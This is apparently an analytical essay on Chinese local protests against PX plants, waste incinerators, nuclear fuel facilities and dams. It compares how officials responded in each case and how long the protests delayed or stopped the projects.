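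In Chengdu, another southwestern city, officials prevented a protest planned for the same weekend in May 2013 against a petrochemical complex with a PX plant in nearby Pengzhou. They made Saturday and Sunday working days, kept students at school, closed the central square and told print shops to report any order that mentioned PX. No large protest took place, and the PX plant was reportedly built in secret.

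Meanwhile the central government tried to improve PX's reputation. *China's Anti-Paraxylene Movements and Government's Responses* (Shan 2014) describes a large publicity campaign under Xi Jinping, who had become Party leader in late 2012. In June 2013 the People's Daily compared the cancer risk from PX to that from coffee.

### Maoming, 2014

Maoming, in western Guangdong, had been a petrochemical city for half a century. The city government and the local petrochemical company, part of Sinopec, planned a 3.5 billion yuan project that included capacity for 600,000 tonnes of paraxylene a year. The company's existing plants were less than 5 km from the city centre.

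Officials had prepared for opposition by visiting Jiujiang, a city that had won a PX project without a large protest, and by filling the local newspaper with articles about the chemical's safety. Schools and the petrochemical company circulated a pledge to support the project and not to spread rumours. Teachers said that students who refused to sign would not graduate. The pledge made people so angry that students at several schools later refused to sign it.

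Lee and Ho (2014) describe the 2014 protests against the paraxylene plant in Maoming in *Les manifestations de 2014 contre l'usine PX de Maoming*. Lee comes from Maoming, joined the protests, and interviewed more than 30 participants and 20 other residents, so the study's evidence is unusually detailed but mostly from the protesters' side.

On the morning of 30 March a crowd gathered outside the city government's headquarters with no leader or plan. People started marching after a young woman began to shout slogans. One participant estimated that the crowd grew from 1,000 or 2,000 to about 7,000 along the route, while the study's estimate for the whole day is in the tens of thousands. No official came out to meet them. At about three in the afternoon some young people threw eggs and bottles of urine at the police. An hour later the police beat people while clearing the area. The crowd returned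 in the evening and overturned an official car that people thought was the mayor's, and by midnight a police vehicle was on fire.

The second day was peaceful until about six in the evening, when armed police from neighbouring cities used tear gas and batons. Maoming's leaders lacked the authority to summon these forces, so Lee and Ho infer that the provincial government approved their use.

The paper attributes the violence mainly to the lack of organisation. Most people in the crowd were strangers who had read anonymous messages online, so nobody had the authority to restrain those who wanted to fight. When officials finally offered to talk on the third day, the protesters' representatives did not know one another and gave only their personal opinions. People with more education and better contacts mostly worked for the state or its companies, which ordered their staff to stay away. Officials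 concluded that they would lose less by using force than by negotiating.

The peaceful protest in Dalian weakens this explanation, because that crowd had no organisers either. The clearest difference is that a senior official talked to the crowd in Dalian, while nobody did so in Maoming on the first day. Lee and Ho also treat Maoming as the exception to a history of police restraint, but police in Ningbo had used tear gas 17 months earlier. Disorganisation probably made the violence in Maoming harder to stop, but the officials' silence may have done more to start it.

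In early April the government said it would not begin the project until citizens had reached a "consensus". It also said it would not proceed if most residents objected, according to Dialogue Earth's *Residents in Maoming protest against PX production*. Dialogue Earth later described the project as shelved. Lee and Ho found no further announcement by June 2014, and residents assumed the "consensus" would appear sooner or later and the plant would follow.

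### Jinshan, 2015

The largest PX protest took place in Jinshan, a coastal district of Shanghai, against the relocation of chemical production to the district. After a series of accidents at the Gaoqiao chemical plant elsewhere in the city, people heard that Shanghai and Sinopec had agreed to move its production to Jinshan. On 22 June 2015 the government denied planning a PX plant there, but a local official soon said the project was at the planning stage.

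Residents held sit-ins and marches for days. Late on 26 June officials announced that they had stopped the environmental assessment, but the crowd grew that night to an estimated 50,000, probably because many people no longer believed official statements. The protests ended on 30 June after officials pledged to halt the project. Police did not use violence on the scale seen in Maoming. The pledge kept the accident-prone plant out of Jinshan but left it beside its existing neighbours, at least for the time being.

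### Why only Xiamen moved its plant

Li, Liu and Koppenjan (2019) compared Xiamen, Dalian and Kunming in *Government strategies in addressing three protests against PX plants in urban China*. They used a most-similar-system design, in which researchers choose cases that are alike in many ways but have different outcomes. Conditions shared by all the cases cannot explain the difference, so researchers look for conditions that vary with the outcome.

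Li's thesis compares the same three cities on seven conditions: the size and form of the protest, the positions of higher levels of government and the national media, the stage of the project, the involvement of activists, and unforeseen events. Size does not explain the difference, since Dalian's protest was larger than Xiamen's. Form does not explain it either, since all three protests were mostly peaceful.

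Li and colleagues conclude that three conditions were decisive: what higher levels of government wanted, what the national media favoured, and how much local officials thought they would lose by changing course. In Xiamen, the national environmental regulator urged a rethink, the People's Daily backed the move, and construction had barely begun. In Dalian, the plant was already running and fitted a national plan to revive the northeast. Kunming's refinery had the NDRC's approval and depended on a pipeline that was nearly complete. They argue that contradictory pressures and earlier commitments leave local governments little room to respond to residents.

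The explanation is plausible, but three cases cannot show which condition mattered most, because all three conditions favoured moving the plant in Xiamen and opposed a move in the other two cities. It is also unclear whether support from Beijing caused Xiamen's success or partly resulted from the protest. In the spring of 2007 the NDRC's team had said that moving the plant was impossible. The regulator's advice came after the march, and the People's Daily article came after the online vote.

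### What officials announced and what happened later

Some promises had conditions so vague that they meant little. Officials in Kunming and Maoming said they would respect the wishes of "most" residents or wait for a "consensus", but they kept the power to judge what residents wanted. The promise in Dalian was clear, but it had no deadline and no one to enforce it.

Partly untrue announcements of victory helped bring people out to later protests. A small-business owner in Maoming told Lee and Ho that protesters had forced the cancellation of the plants in Xiamen, Dalian and Ningbo, and that Maoming could do the same. But Xiamen's plant had moved and Dalian's was still running.

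| City and year | Stage of project | Largest reported protest | What officials announced | What happened later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xiamen, 2007 | Construction had just begun | 8,000–10,000 | Pause, then a move to Zhangzhou | Built in Zhangzhou; explosions in 2013 and 2015 |
| Dalian, 2011 | Running since 2009 | 12,000 | Plant would close and move | Production resumed; no final decision on the move by 2016 |
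| Ningbo, 2012 | Planned | More than 1,000 | Project dropped | Project stayed dropped; another company opened a PX plant in the city in 2016 |
| Kunming, 2013 | Approved, not yet under construction | 2,000–3,000 | No PX project if most residents objected | Refinery opened in 2017; PX unit still planned in 2016 |
| Maoming, 2014 | Planned | 7,000 to tens of thousands | No start without a "consensus" | Shelved |
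| Shanghai (Jinshan), 2015 | Planned | 50,000 | Assessment stopped, project halted | Halted as of 30 June 2015; later fate unclear |

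## Protests against waste incinerators

When officials cancel a PX plant, polyester makers can buy the chemical elsewhere. But a city has to dispose of its household rubbish every day, and fairly close to home, because hauling it is expensive. If residents block an incinerator, the city needs either another site or a way to win over the people at the first one.

Panyu, a district of the southern city of Guangzhou, had few options for disposing of its waste. In 2009 Guangzhou required Panyu to dispose of its own waste, about 1,600 tonnes a day, according to a US consulate cable republished in Scoop's *Cablegate*. An official told China Daily (2009) that the district expected 2,200 tonnes a day by 2010 and could not find land for a large landfill. *NIMBYism, Waste Incineration, and Environmental Governance in China* (Huang and Yang, 2020) reports that burning waste cuts its volume by 80 to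 95%. The central government wanted cities to burn half of the country's household waste by 2020.

Residents had good reasons to object. Each tonne of burned waste leaves about 30 kg of fly ash, which contains dioxins and other carcinogens and is expensive to treat. Chinese rubbish is wet, which makes it hard to keep a furnace hot enough to burn it safely. Huang and Yang add that companies often won contracts with low bids and then cut costs. Local regulators were reluctant to close a dirty incinerator, partly because rubbish could immediately start piling up in the city. When an environmental group asked 122 plants for data in 2013, only 30 sent anything relevant and ten gave figures for dioxins.

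### Liulitun and Asuwei in Beijing

In the mid-2000s Beijing planned to open three incinerators by 2008. One was to stand beside a landfill in Liulitun, in the northwestern district of Haidian, where the city had also let developers build housing. *Après moi, le deluge* (2025), by the activist and writer Ma, recounts that after the new residents found out, hundreds of them gathered outside the national environmental regulator on 5 June 2007, four days after the Xiamen march. Two days later the regulator barred construction until Beijing had consulted the public more widely.

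That protection did not last. The official who had announced it lost influence in 2008, and that September, after lobbying by local governments, the environment ministry gave provinces back the power to approve incinerators. It also set a minimum distance of 300 metres between incinerators and public facilities, which critics thought the ministry had tailored to Liulitun. Beijing revived the project, residents campaigned again, and officials paused it a second time in 2009. In 2011 Haidian's Party chief confirmed that the district would not build the incinerator at Liulitun. Wang Weiping, a waste expert, admitted that residents' fierce objections were a major reason, according to SHINE's *Pollution fear cancels Beijing power plant plan*.

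The project moved to Dagong, a village in the hills on Haidian's western edge, although China Daily's *High-profile opposition* (2016) lists the result as "Project canceled". Bondes's *Chinese Environmental Contention* (2019), based mainly on fieldwork between 2011 and 2013, reports that people in Dagong did not fight the plant because they thought officials would resettle them whatever they did. Staff at a nearby temple and a military base complained through their own institutions, but they soon faced reprisals and stopped. Workers finished the incinerator, and the villagers moved out, in 2014 and 2015.

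Asuwei, in the northern district of Changping, also had a landfill. In August 2009, wealthy homeowners from nearby villas began protesting against plans for an incinerator. They drove through Beijing in motorcades and demonstrated outside an exhibition centre, where police detained some of them. They then changed tactics and wrote a long research report on the dangers of incineration. One organiser said in Dialogue Earth's *Stand-off over waste incineration in Beijing* that they wanted to defeat incineration "on the policy level". Officials paused the project, and one of the leading activists began to cooperate with the government.

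The people of Asuwei wanted different things. Villagers in the older settlements had put up with the landfill's smell for years and wanted the government to pay for them to move away. In 2013 they blocked a road over resettlement. Officials revived the incinerator project in 2014. The following April, only about 20 residents protested outside a small public hearing on it, according to Caixin's *Residents of Beijing Community Renew Protest against Waste Incineration Plant* (2015).

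Residents of both Liulitun and Asuwei were well-off, well-informed and persistent, so those qualities cannot explain why only Liulitun's incinerator was moved. Haidian, the district that includes Liulitun, had another site where villagers did not resist. In Asuwei, the people living closest to the landfill stood to gain if the project finally led officials to resettle them, which probably weakened the opposition.

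### Panyu, 2009

Panyu's local legislature authorised an incinerator in 2002, and by 2006 planners had chosen a former landfill in Huijiang village as the site. Most people nearby learned of it only in 2009. Many were homeowners who organised online, and they had heard that cancer was unusually common around Guangzhou's first incinerator, which opened in the Likeng area in 2005. Hundreds marched in November. City officials at first said construction would go ahead. SHINE's *Nays delay incinerator* reports that in December the district's Party secretary told a meeting of more than 100 residents that officials had called off the project because residents strongly disagreed with it.

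A journalist writing for Dialogue Earth a few years later described Panyu as a deadlock in which the government could neither cancel the project nor start it. The city published five candidate sites in April 2011 and chose one in May 2013, in a rural area that China Daily places in the neighbouring district of Nansha. Construction was due to finish in June 2016. By September 2021, Guangzhou had 12 incinerators and could burn 33,000 tonnes of waste a day, more than any other Chinese city, according to China Daily's *New garbage-burning power plants start in Guangzhou* (2021).

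Publishing a list of sites was a real change for a government that had tried to build without asking anyone. The list also made it harder for any one neighbourhood to argue that officials had singled it out. But the change did not help Yongxing, the village beside the Likeng incinerator. Panyu's campaigners had visited the village and helped its residents to organise, which won the villagers national press coverage, but their petitions still failed. Part of the incinerator exploded in 2012, and a second phase opened there the following year.

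### Yuhang, 2014

In Hangzhou, the capital of the eastern province of Zhejiang, waste grew by more than 10% a year in the 2000s while disposal capacity barely increased. In 2012 the city began planning an incinerator that would burn 3,000 tonnes a day, on the site of an abandoned quarry in Jiufeng village, in Yuhang district. Most people living nearby knew nothing about it until April 2014, when a provincial office posted a notice online.

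More than 20,000 people signed a petition against the plant, and volunteers campaigned in every community within 12 km. They received no real answer. On 8 May some residents saw surveying equipment arrive at the quarry and thought construction was about to start. Hundreds began to gather there every day. On 10 May the district government announced that all work would stop and that construction would not begin without public support. More than 5,000 people still protested, and some blocked traffic, overturned vehicles and fought with police. Dozens of local officials appear to have resigned in protest at the project. A vice-mayor of Hangzhou then repeated the district's promise on the city's behalf.

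Police detained 53 people for disorder and seven more for spreading "rumours", according to *Dozens Held Over Violent Waste Incinerator Protest in Eastern Chinese City* (2014). Trevaskes's *An Old Approach to New Protests* describes a joint notice from police, prosecutors and courts with photographs of wanted protesters. Officials later made offers to the villages, after these arrests.

### How Yuhang's officials won consent

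Hangzhou had little undeveloped land left, so its leaders could not easily move the plant and decided to persuade the people around the quarry instead. Between May and November 2014 the city sent more than 1,000 officials to the villages. Most of the officials came from the area or had worked there. They made over 25,000 visits and collected about 4,500 comments, according to Guo and Zhang's *T 垃圾焚烧发电厂工程伦理案例*, a university teaching case that draws on reports in the People's Daily.

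The district also paid for residents to see working incinerators in other cities. It began with the leaders of 12 villages, because most people were reluctant to go. More than 4,000 people took part in 82 trips between July and September, including at least one member of 80% of families in the four villages nearest the site. Some visitors sought out people who lived next to the plants and asked what it was like. Huang and Yang report that many came home with most of their fears allayed and then reassured their neighbours.

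Many residents were impressed on these trips by incinerators belonging to Everbright International, a Hong Kong company, so the city chose Everbright to replace the local firm that had held the contract. City and district bodies kept a 30% stake in the operator, according to Global Energy Monitor's *Zhejiang Yuhang Jiufeng power station*, so the government still had a financial interest in a plant it was supposed to regulate.

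The villages also received a large package of benefits:

- **Land:** The city gave Zhongtai, the sub-district that includes Jiufeng, the right to develop 1,000 mu (about 67 hectares) of land for uses other than farming. Chinese planners ration such rights, so they are valuable to local leaders who want to attract business.
- **Public works:** The district set aside 140 million yuan for 117 projects, such as roads, bridges and street lights, and started 71 of them immediately.
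- **Jobs:** It promised to invest another 2.08 billion yuan, mainly in rural tourism.
- **Continuing payments:** From 2017 Hangzhou added 75 yuan to its fee of 260 yuan for each tonne of waste, to fund improvements in the areas that dispose of it.

Zhongtai has about 24,000 residents, so the public works and promised investment came to roughly 90,000 yuan per person. Little of this was cash for households, and the district presumably hoped to earn back the tourism investment. The surcharge may have mattered more in the long run. If it applies to all 3,000 tonnes the plant burns each day, it raises about 82 million yuan a year.

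Residents worried about their water and tea plantations as well as the air. Officials promised that the plant would discharge no waste water, treat its fly ash and meet the European Union's 2000 emission standards, which were stricter than China's. They invited villagers' representatives to watch the survey of the site's geology and groundwater, and later put monitoring equipment in the villages. At a public meeting, experts answered questions about dioxins and ash. A large screen outside the finished plant shows its emissions, and visitors can take tours.

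The province again announced that it was considering the project on 11 September 2014, and nobody protested. Officials surveyed residents and reported a favourable result. Construction began on the original site on 14 April 2015. About 80 village representatives met at the finished plant in September 2017 and agreed that it could start, according to Beijing Review's *From Waste To Wealth*. The plant now burns about a third of Hangzhou's household waste.

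It is hard to judge how freely the villagers consented. Beijing Review, a state magazine, relied on an Everbright manager for much of its account. Guo and Zhang blame the protest on self-styled environmentalists with hidden motives, which is the official version. Huang and Yang did their own interviews and regard the settlement as a model, but they also report that officials pressured key individuals to "maintain stability". People who had seen the police looking for their neighbours had reason to keep quiet in September. But arrests do not explain why thousands of people went on the trips, and if fear had been enough, the city would not have needed to change the contractor, the emission limits and the distribution of the money.

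*From "not in my backyard" to "please in my backyard"* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes another incinerator whose former opponents came to welcome it.

The environment ministry made part of the Yuhang approach national policy. In April 2017 it ordered every incinerator to monitor its emissions automatically, display the readings in public and send them to regulators. Many companies did only the minimum. Just 49 of 428 plants published the readings on their websites in 2019, and many of the public screens were hard to see, according to Dialogue Earth's *Can China’s waste incinerators appease local opposition?* (2020).

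### After Yuhang

Several other cities did not follow Yuhang's example, and used force or carried on as before. In 2015, officials near Langfang, in Hebei province, ordered an incinerator built three years earlier to start up. About 2,000 residents blocked the entrance, saying that nobody had consulted them and that the nearest homes were only 300 to 400 metres away. Police cleared the road, leaving dozens of people injured, according to Radio Free Asia's *Dozens injured, 10 detained in clashes over waste plant in China's Hebei*. In Xi'an in October 2016, police broke up a protest against an incinerator and detained hundreds, according to Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *Anti-Corruption Activist Imprisoned, Police Put Down Mass Environmental Protests in Xi’an* (2016). Bondes lists Xiantao, in the central province of Hubei, among the places where protesters and police clashed violently that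 year.

Protest still worked in some places. In 2016, thousands of people in Zhaoqing, Guangdong, gathered outside a township government and forced it to stop acquiring land for an incinerator. In Panguanying, a village in Hebei, farmers showed that the public consultation in an incinerator project's environmental assessment was fraudulent. They then won a court case, and construction halted.

The Panguanying fraud was not unique. An incinerator in Jixian, on the edge of Tianjin, won approval after an assessment reported that 96.5% of the villagers who answered its questionnaire supported the plant. Residents of six villages just across the border in Hebei said they had never seen any notice about the project, and asked for the names of the 200 people who had answered. According to China Youth Daily in *天津蓟县垃圾焚烧发电厂遭村民抵制* (2016), the Tianjin environmental bureau first refused on privacy grounds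 and later said it had never kept the questionnaires. Yuhang's favourable survey deserves some suspicion for the same reason, though the other evidence of consent there is much stronger.

The best evidence that officials had learned from Yuhang comes from Wuhan, the capital of Hubei. In June 2019 large protests broke out in Yangluo, in the city's Xinzhou district, after officials decided to build an incinerator near homes and schools without consulting residents. The district suspended the project and promised to seek public support before resuming it. On the same day it began posting material online about the benefits of incineration, with pictures of clean plants and contented neighbours, and it used Jiufeng as an example. Xinzhou's officials had copied Hangzhou's publicity but repeated its original mistake of deciding on the project before explaining it to residents. When Huang and Yang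 finished their article, the project's future was still undecided.

The well-known cases make residents' chances of success look better than they are. Johnson, Lora-Wainwright and Lu (2018) identified 54 conflicts over incinerators in *The quest for environmental justice in China* and documented 11 of them in detail. In seven of these, officials moved the plant or halted it indefinitely. The researchers warn that this rate is not typical, because disputes that attract journalists are both easier to document and more likely to succeed.

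Researchers at the environment ministry wrote in 2018 that more than half of China's provinces had met opposition when planning or building incinerators, according to the science magazine The Intellectual (2022). Cities kept building, and by 2022 some of their furnaces stood idle. The Zhoushan Evening News (2026) reports that by May 2026 plants were competing for rubbish and burning waste dug out of old landfills. A city with spare furnaces has little reason to look for a new site, so these disputes should become rarer in the 2020s even if people are still just as unwilling to live beside an incinerator.

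### How long the protests delayed the plants

The table shows the number of years from the first street protest until the incinerator began operating, or until construction finished if the opening date is unknown. For Liulitun and Panyu, the years run until the replacement plant opened or was finished.

| Project | First street protest | What officials did | Plant finished or running | Time since first protest |
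| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liulitun, Beijing | June 2007 | Paused it twice, then moved it to Dagong in 2011 | 2014–15 | 7–8 years |
| Asuwei, Beijing | August 2009 | Paused it, then revived it in 2014 | Still at the hearing stage in April 2015 | More than 5½ years |
| Panyu, Guangzhou | November 2009 | Paused it, then chose a new site in 2013 | Due in June 2016 | About 6½ years |
| Yuhang, Hangzhou | May 2014 | Paused it, then built on the same site | September 2017 | About 3⅓ years |
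| Yangluo, Wuhan | June 2019 | Suspended it | Undecided in early 2020 | Unknown |

These figures overstate the effect of protest because they include construction time. Construction in Yuhang took about two and a half years. If the other plants took as long, protest and the search for a new site delayed Panyu by roughly four years and Liulitun by about five.

The delay in Yuhang was much shorter. Construction began 11 months after the clashes, and officials would have needed some of that time anyway because the developer had not yet submitted an environmental assessment when the protests began. Hangzhou moved this quickly by providing land, public works and a permanent share of its waste fees, which it could afford.

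## Protests against nuclear fuel plants and dams

Nuclear fuel plants and large dams are a better test than incinerators and PX plants of whether residents could stop a Chinese data centre that matters to Beijing. Cities wanted most of the incinerators and PX plants for their own reasons, and a mayor might give up a city's own project but not one that matters to Beijing. Big state companies build nuclear fuel plants and large dams, and national energy plans often include them. Residents blocked two nuclear sites within days of taking to the streets. At two dams, officials responded to protests with mass arrests or armed police.

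### Heshan, 2013

Before a reactor can use uranium, separate plants convert it into a gas, enrich it (raise the share of the isotope that splits easily), and make it into fuel pellets and rods. China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC), the state company that dominates the fuel industry, planned to do all of this on one site in Heshan, a small city in Guangdong's Pearl River Delta. Its partner was China General Nuclear (CGN), a reactor operator then based in Guangdong. The site was 30 km from the centre of Jiangmen, the larger city that Heshan belongs to.

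Qiu puts the cost of the complex at 37 billion yuan ($6 billion). World Nuclear News' *Guangdong nuclear fuel centre 'cancelled'* gives 45 billion, and reports that the complex was to make about two thirds of the fuel the two companies' reactors needed. Guangdong's planning commission approved the project in December 2012 and named it a key project for the next five years. By March the local government had signed a contract with the companies.

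According to Green's *China cancels nuclear fuel centre following protests*, officials told the people who would lose their land only that an industrial park would be built there. Green reports that families in four villages received compensation within two or three weeks, but a farmer told Qiu that officials had claimed the land and paid nothing before the project ended.

On 4 July 2013 the local government posted a notice that it was assessing the project's risk to social stability and would take comments for ten days. Most residents first learned of the plant from this notice. Fear of leaks spread quickly online, and officials could not calm it. Green describes an official question-and-answer page that addressed the danger of wartime bombing by explaining that international law protects civilian nuclear plants. Green also quotes an official who found that further explanation only made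 more people suspect they were being lied to.

On 12 July more than 1,000 people went to the Heshan government's offices, by Green's count, while DW's *No to uranium-enrichment plant* (2013) reports hundreds. The next day a one-line statement on a government website said Heshan would "respect the public opinion" and not consider the project. Many people did not believe it. According to Global Voices' *Protests Crush Nuclear Complex Plans in Southern China* (2013), hundreds rallied again on 14 July to demand a formal written document, and two vice-mayors came out to reassure them. Jiangmen's Party chief also told the crowd that officials had scrapped the project for good.

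The pressure to cancel the project came mainly from elsewhere in the delta, not from the villagers next to the site. A Heshan official told Qiu that people elsewhere were "the real pressure", and the farmer said that neighbours had not worried much at first. Officials cancelled the project before the consultants had finished the stability assessment, so the assessment did not decide the matter. The consultants said they would complete it anyway.

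World Nuclear News offers another reason why the companies gave up the site. The central agency that owns state companies was negotiating to buy most of CGN's shares, and CGN was about to move its headquarters from Guangdong to Beijing. This may explain why neither company fought for Heshan, but not why the cancellation came one day after the march or why Guangdong's government later wanted to revive the project, as the World Nuclear Association's *China's Nuclear Fuel Cycle* reports.

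Beijing was also less committed to the project than the names of the two companies suggest. Heshan's mayor said the city "will not apply for approval" (China Daily, 2013), so the project still lacked approval from higher authorities. The mayor could withdraw it without asking any minister to reverse a decision.

### Where the uranium work went

Commenters quoted by Global Voices expected the plant to reappear elsewhere. One wondered which unlucky inland city would get it, and another predicted a move to nearby Xinhui. Their expectation was reasonable, and Zhang (2015) reported in *China's Uranium Enrichment Complex* that several local governments were competing to host the complex because they thought it would help their economies.

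CNNC and CGN had planned two fuel parks from the start, one in the south and one near Beijing. After the cancellation in Heshan, they went ahead with the northern park, at Cangzhou in Hebei, and looked for another site in Guangdong. The World Nuclear Association expected production at Cangzhou to begin in 2018.

CNNC instead enlarged its existing plants in the inland cities of Lanzhou, Hanzhong and Emeishan, and the enrichment work seems to have gone to neither place. Heshan was to provide between 5 and 7 million separative work units (SWU, the unit of enrichment capacity) a year. In 2015 Zhang estimated China's civilian capacity at about 4.5 million SWU a year, with another 2 million under construction. By the end of 2023 it had reached about 11 million, all of it in those three cities, according to Zhang (2023), in *China started operation of two new enrichment plants in 2023*. That was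 enough for 70 gigawatts of reactors, the government's target for 2025.

Zhang's satellite images also suggest that CNNC did not badly need Heshan's capacity. They show that the company stopped building two of the inland extensions around the end of 2015 and left them unfinished, one until 2019 and the other until 2022.

The same is probably true of fuel rods. The companies expanded their existing factories in Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, and Yibin, in Sichuan. Qiu notes that both factories are downtown, so this work was already going on near many homes. CGN also joined a Kazakh company to build a fuel plant in Kazakhstan. No document ties these projects to the cancellation of the Heshan project, so they are not strictly relocations of it, but together they did much of the work planned for Heshan.

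### Lianyungang, 2016

A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel in acid to recover its uranium and plutonium. CNNC and the French company Areva, now called Orano, began studying one for China in 2007 and signed a series of agreements over the next eight years. The plant was to handle 800 tonnes of fuel a year, cost 100 billion yuan ($15 billion) and be built from 2020 to 2030. It had more political backing than Heshan because the French government also wanted the sale.

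In the summer of 2016, reports named Lianyungang, a port in Jiangsu province, as the likely site. The city is next to the Tianwan nuclear power station, where a widely read AI scenario places a giant Chinese data centre. Ships could bring used fuel to the coast, whereas fuel for a plant in Gansu, in the northwest, would have to travel about 3,000 km by road or rail.

Thousands of residents began protesting on Saturday 6 August, according to Cang's *Nuclear processing site suspended* (2016). DW's *Nuclear waste project put on hold* (2016) reports clashes with police. CNNC tried to calm the protesters by saying that no city had been chosen yet. One of its subsidiaries said that site work had started in at least six provinces, according to World Nuclear News' *Reprocessing plant siting work halted in Lianyungang*. Taipei Times (2016) quotes a company official as saying that the central government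 would make the final choice.

On Wednesday 10 August the city government announced that it would "suspend the site selection and preliminary work". The protesters had called for outright cancellation and this was formally only a pause, but it gave them most of what they wanted. NS Energy reports that police banned unauthorised gatherings the same day, which made it dangerous to keep demanding cancellation.

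The pause has lasted, but the protest may not be the main reason. In 2018 Orano and CNNC signed an agreement for preparatory work costing about €20 million, and Nuclear Engineering International reported that earlier talks had run into trouble over the price. France's finance minister called the negotiations extraordinarily difficult and valued the deal at €10 billion, Business Recorder reports, down from the €15 billion that Areva's former head had mentioned a decade before. An industry source told the same outlet that a contract was unlikely soon because China was no closer to choosing a location. The protest made a site harder to find, but the two sides also disagreed widely on price. More recently, Power Magazine still described the talks as "long-running".

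China meanwhile built its own reprocessing plants in Jinta, a Gansu county that had once been a candidate site for the French plant. *China has started operation of its demonstration reprocessing plant* (Zhang, 2026) reports that CNNC began building the first in 2015, a year before the protest, the second in late 2019 and the third in 2023. Zhang concludes from satellite images and Chinese accounts that the first had started operating by mid-2025. Kobayashi (2026), in *China’s Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing Facility Begins Operation*, saw regular steam from January 2026 and also takes it to be running. Each plant can probably handle 200 tonnes a year, so the three together would have three quarters of the French plant's planned capacity.

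The first plant came before the protest, so it cannot be a relocation. The other two might have gone ahead anyway, because Chinese planners wanted domestic plants as well as a French one. The clearest drawback of losing the coastal site is transport. Trucks already carry used fuel 3,700 km from the Daya Bay power station in Guangdong to Gansu, where the World Nuclear Association says public and local government support for reprocessing is strong.

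In the 1980s more than a million people signed a petition against the Daya Bay nuclear power station, which worried residents of nearby Hong Kong, but the government built it anyway (The World of Chinese, 2016). Hong Kong was then a British colony, so no mainland mayor had to keep order among the objectors.

### Pengze and the inland reactors

China built all of its early nuclear power stations on the coast. Around 2008, three inland provinces chose sites for their own, including Pengze, a county on the Yangtze River in Jiangxi. The county stood to gain jobs and tax revenue, and residents built guest houses for the workers they expected, according to Shine's *Tale of 2 towns at odds over nuclear power plant*.

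People in Wangjiang, a county across the river in Anhui province, would share the plant's danger but not its revenue. The site was 10 km from the centre of Wangjiang and 3 km from one of its villages, according to a ChinaFile article. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, four retired Wangjiang officials, including the former head of the county court, petitioned against the plant. They knew how to write to the right offices, and they won over their county government, which publicly accused the developer of falsifying its environmental assessment, Nuclear Monitor reports.

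The dispute shows how residents can gain official allies when a plant is across an administrative border. Wangjiang's leaders had nothing to lose by opposing the plant, because the investment belonged to another province. The petitioners were trying to prevent a restart, because the central government had already halted construction after Fukushima, as International Rivers' *China’s Nuclear Backlash Fosters Local Power* explains.

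The Pengze project never restarted. In November 2014 the State Council published an energy plan that called for new nuclear projects on the east coast but only feasibility studies inland, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in China*. Global Energy Monitor's *Jiangxi Pengze nuclear power plant* lists the units as cancelled in 2021, but this status is inferred, and no official announcement of a cancellation is known. China still has no commercial nuclear power station inland. Fukushima and the caution of leaders in Beijing explain most of that, and Wangjiang's part in it is impossible to measure. Central support is not reliable protection for a project, since in this case it disappeared within weeks of an accident in another country.

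### Pubugou, 2004

The Pubugou dam is on the Dadu River in Hanyuan, a mainly Han Chinese county in Sichuan. Guodian, one of the country's five big state power companies, was already building the dam in 2004, and it was to displace more than 100,000 people. The farmers who protested wanted more money for the land and homes they would lose, and did not ask Guodian to abandon the dam.

On Thursday 28 October, the day Guodian planned to block the river, farmers forced the company to stop work. The next day they marched on the county government with a protester's body, according to Taipei Times (2004), which relied partly on a Hong Kong newspaper. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Massive Protests Erupt in Sichuan, Protestors Briefly Detain Provincial Party Secretary* (2004) puts the crowd at up to 60,000, and Taipei Times at up to 100,000. Either number would make it larger than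 any of the PX protests. Sichuan's Party secretary came to investigate and was trapped in a building with tens of thousands of people outside.

About 10,000 armed police moved in. According to Probe International (2004), a Canadian group that monitors dams, foreign and Hong Kong media reported three or four deaths, which nobody could confirm, and mainland newspapers printed nothing. The Party secretary left without promising better compensation. Probe International later reported that in November 2006 the authorities executed a 20-year-old who had taken part, without first telling the family or the lawyer.

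The protest therefore only delayed the dam. Guodian resumed work, and the dam began generating electricity in 2009. Beijing and the province had committed to developing this stretch of river, and Guodian had already spent heavily there. Meeting the protesters' demand for money would have cost little compared with losing the dam, yet officials treated the protest mainly as a threat to order.

### The Nu River

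The Nu River flows from Tibet through the gorges of Yunnan into Myanmar, where it is called the Salween. In the early 2000s, power companies and Yunnan officials planned 13 dams on the river, in a valley that is home to several ethnic minorities and lies partly inside a UNESCO World Heritage site. Scientists, journalists and environmental groups campaigned against the dams, and Chinese and foreign newspapers covered the dispute. In 2004, Premier Wen Jiabao suspended the scheme until officials had assessed its environmental effects.

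The halt did not end the project. Global Issues' *Dam Plans Open Gates to Tough Choices Ahead* (2010) reports that the government never published the assessment, saying that plans for an international river are a state secret. Developers cut the scheme to four dams and continued preliminary work. In 2008 the national planning agency listed dams on the Nu as key projects, and in January 2013 the State Council announced that construction of five of the original 13 would start by 2015, according to River Resource Hub. Jacobs (2013) reported from the valley that the Nu had little time left as a free-flowing river.

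But no construction on the main river followed. The government's next hydropower plan, published in November 2016, left out the Nu, the Lowy Institute reports. Yu Xiaogang, who founded the environmental group Green Watershed and helped lead the campaign, told The Diplomat that no earlier national five-year energy plan had excluded all 13 dams (*China's Myanmar Dam Hypocrisy*, 2017). The river remained undammed in August 2025, although people along it still feared that developers would return (Sabillo, *Asia's longest free-flowing river faces threats of dams and diversions*, 2025).

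Supporters of the dams told National Geographic (2016) that the projects were on hold partly because China had more electricity than it could use. Zhang Boting, an engineer at a hydropower society, expected that growing demand would "eventually" get them built. The surplus cannot explain Wen's order in 2004, however, and without that order companies might have finished several of the dams before the surplus appeared. The campaign probably won the delay, and the surplus then helped to prolong it.

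### Kamtok, 2024

Kamtok, or Gangtuo in Chinese, is a planned 1.1-gigawatt dam on the upper Yangtze, in a Tibetan part of Sichuan. It is the sixth in a proposed chain of 13. The reservoir would flood at least two villages and six monasteries and displace thousands of people. Some of the monasteries contain 14th-century Buddhist frescoes, and even some Chinese scholars and Party officials have stressed their value, according to Free Tibet's *China’s Hydropower ‘Battlefield’ in Tibet*.

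On 14 February 2024 villagers gathered peacefully at the government offices of Derge county to ask officials to reconsider the dam. Human Rights Watch (2024) cites reports of at least 300 people, while the International Campaign for Tibet (2024) says more than 100. Monks and villagers later begged visiting officials to spare the monasteries. Late that month police beat and arrested hundreds of people, according to the International Tibet Network's *Briefing on the Current Situation in Dege County, Eastern Tibet* (2024). Police released most of them after about a month but kept several community leaders in detention.

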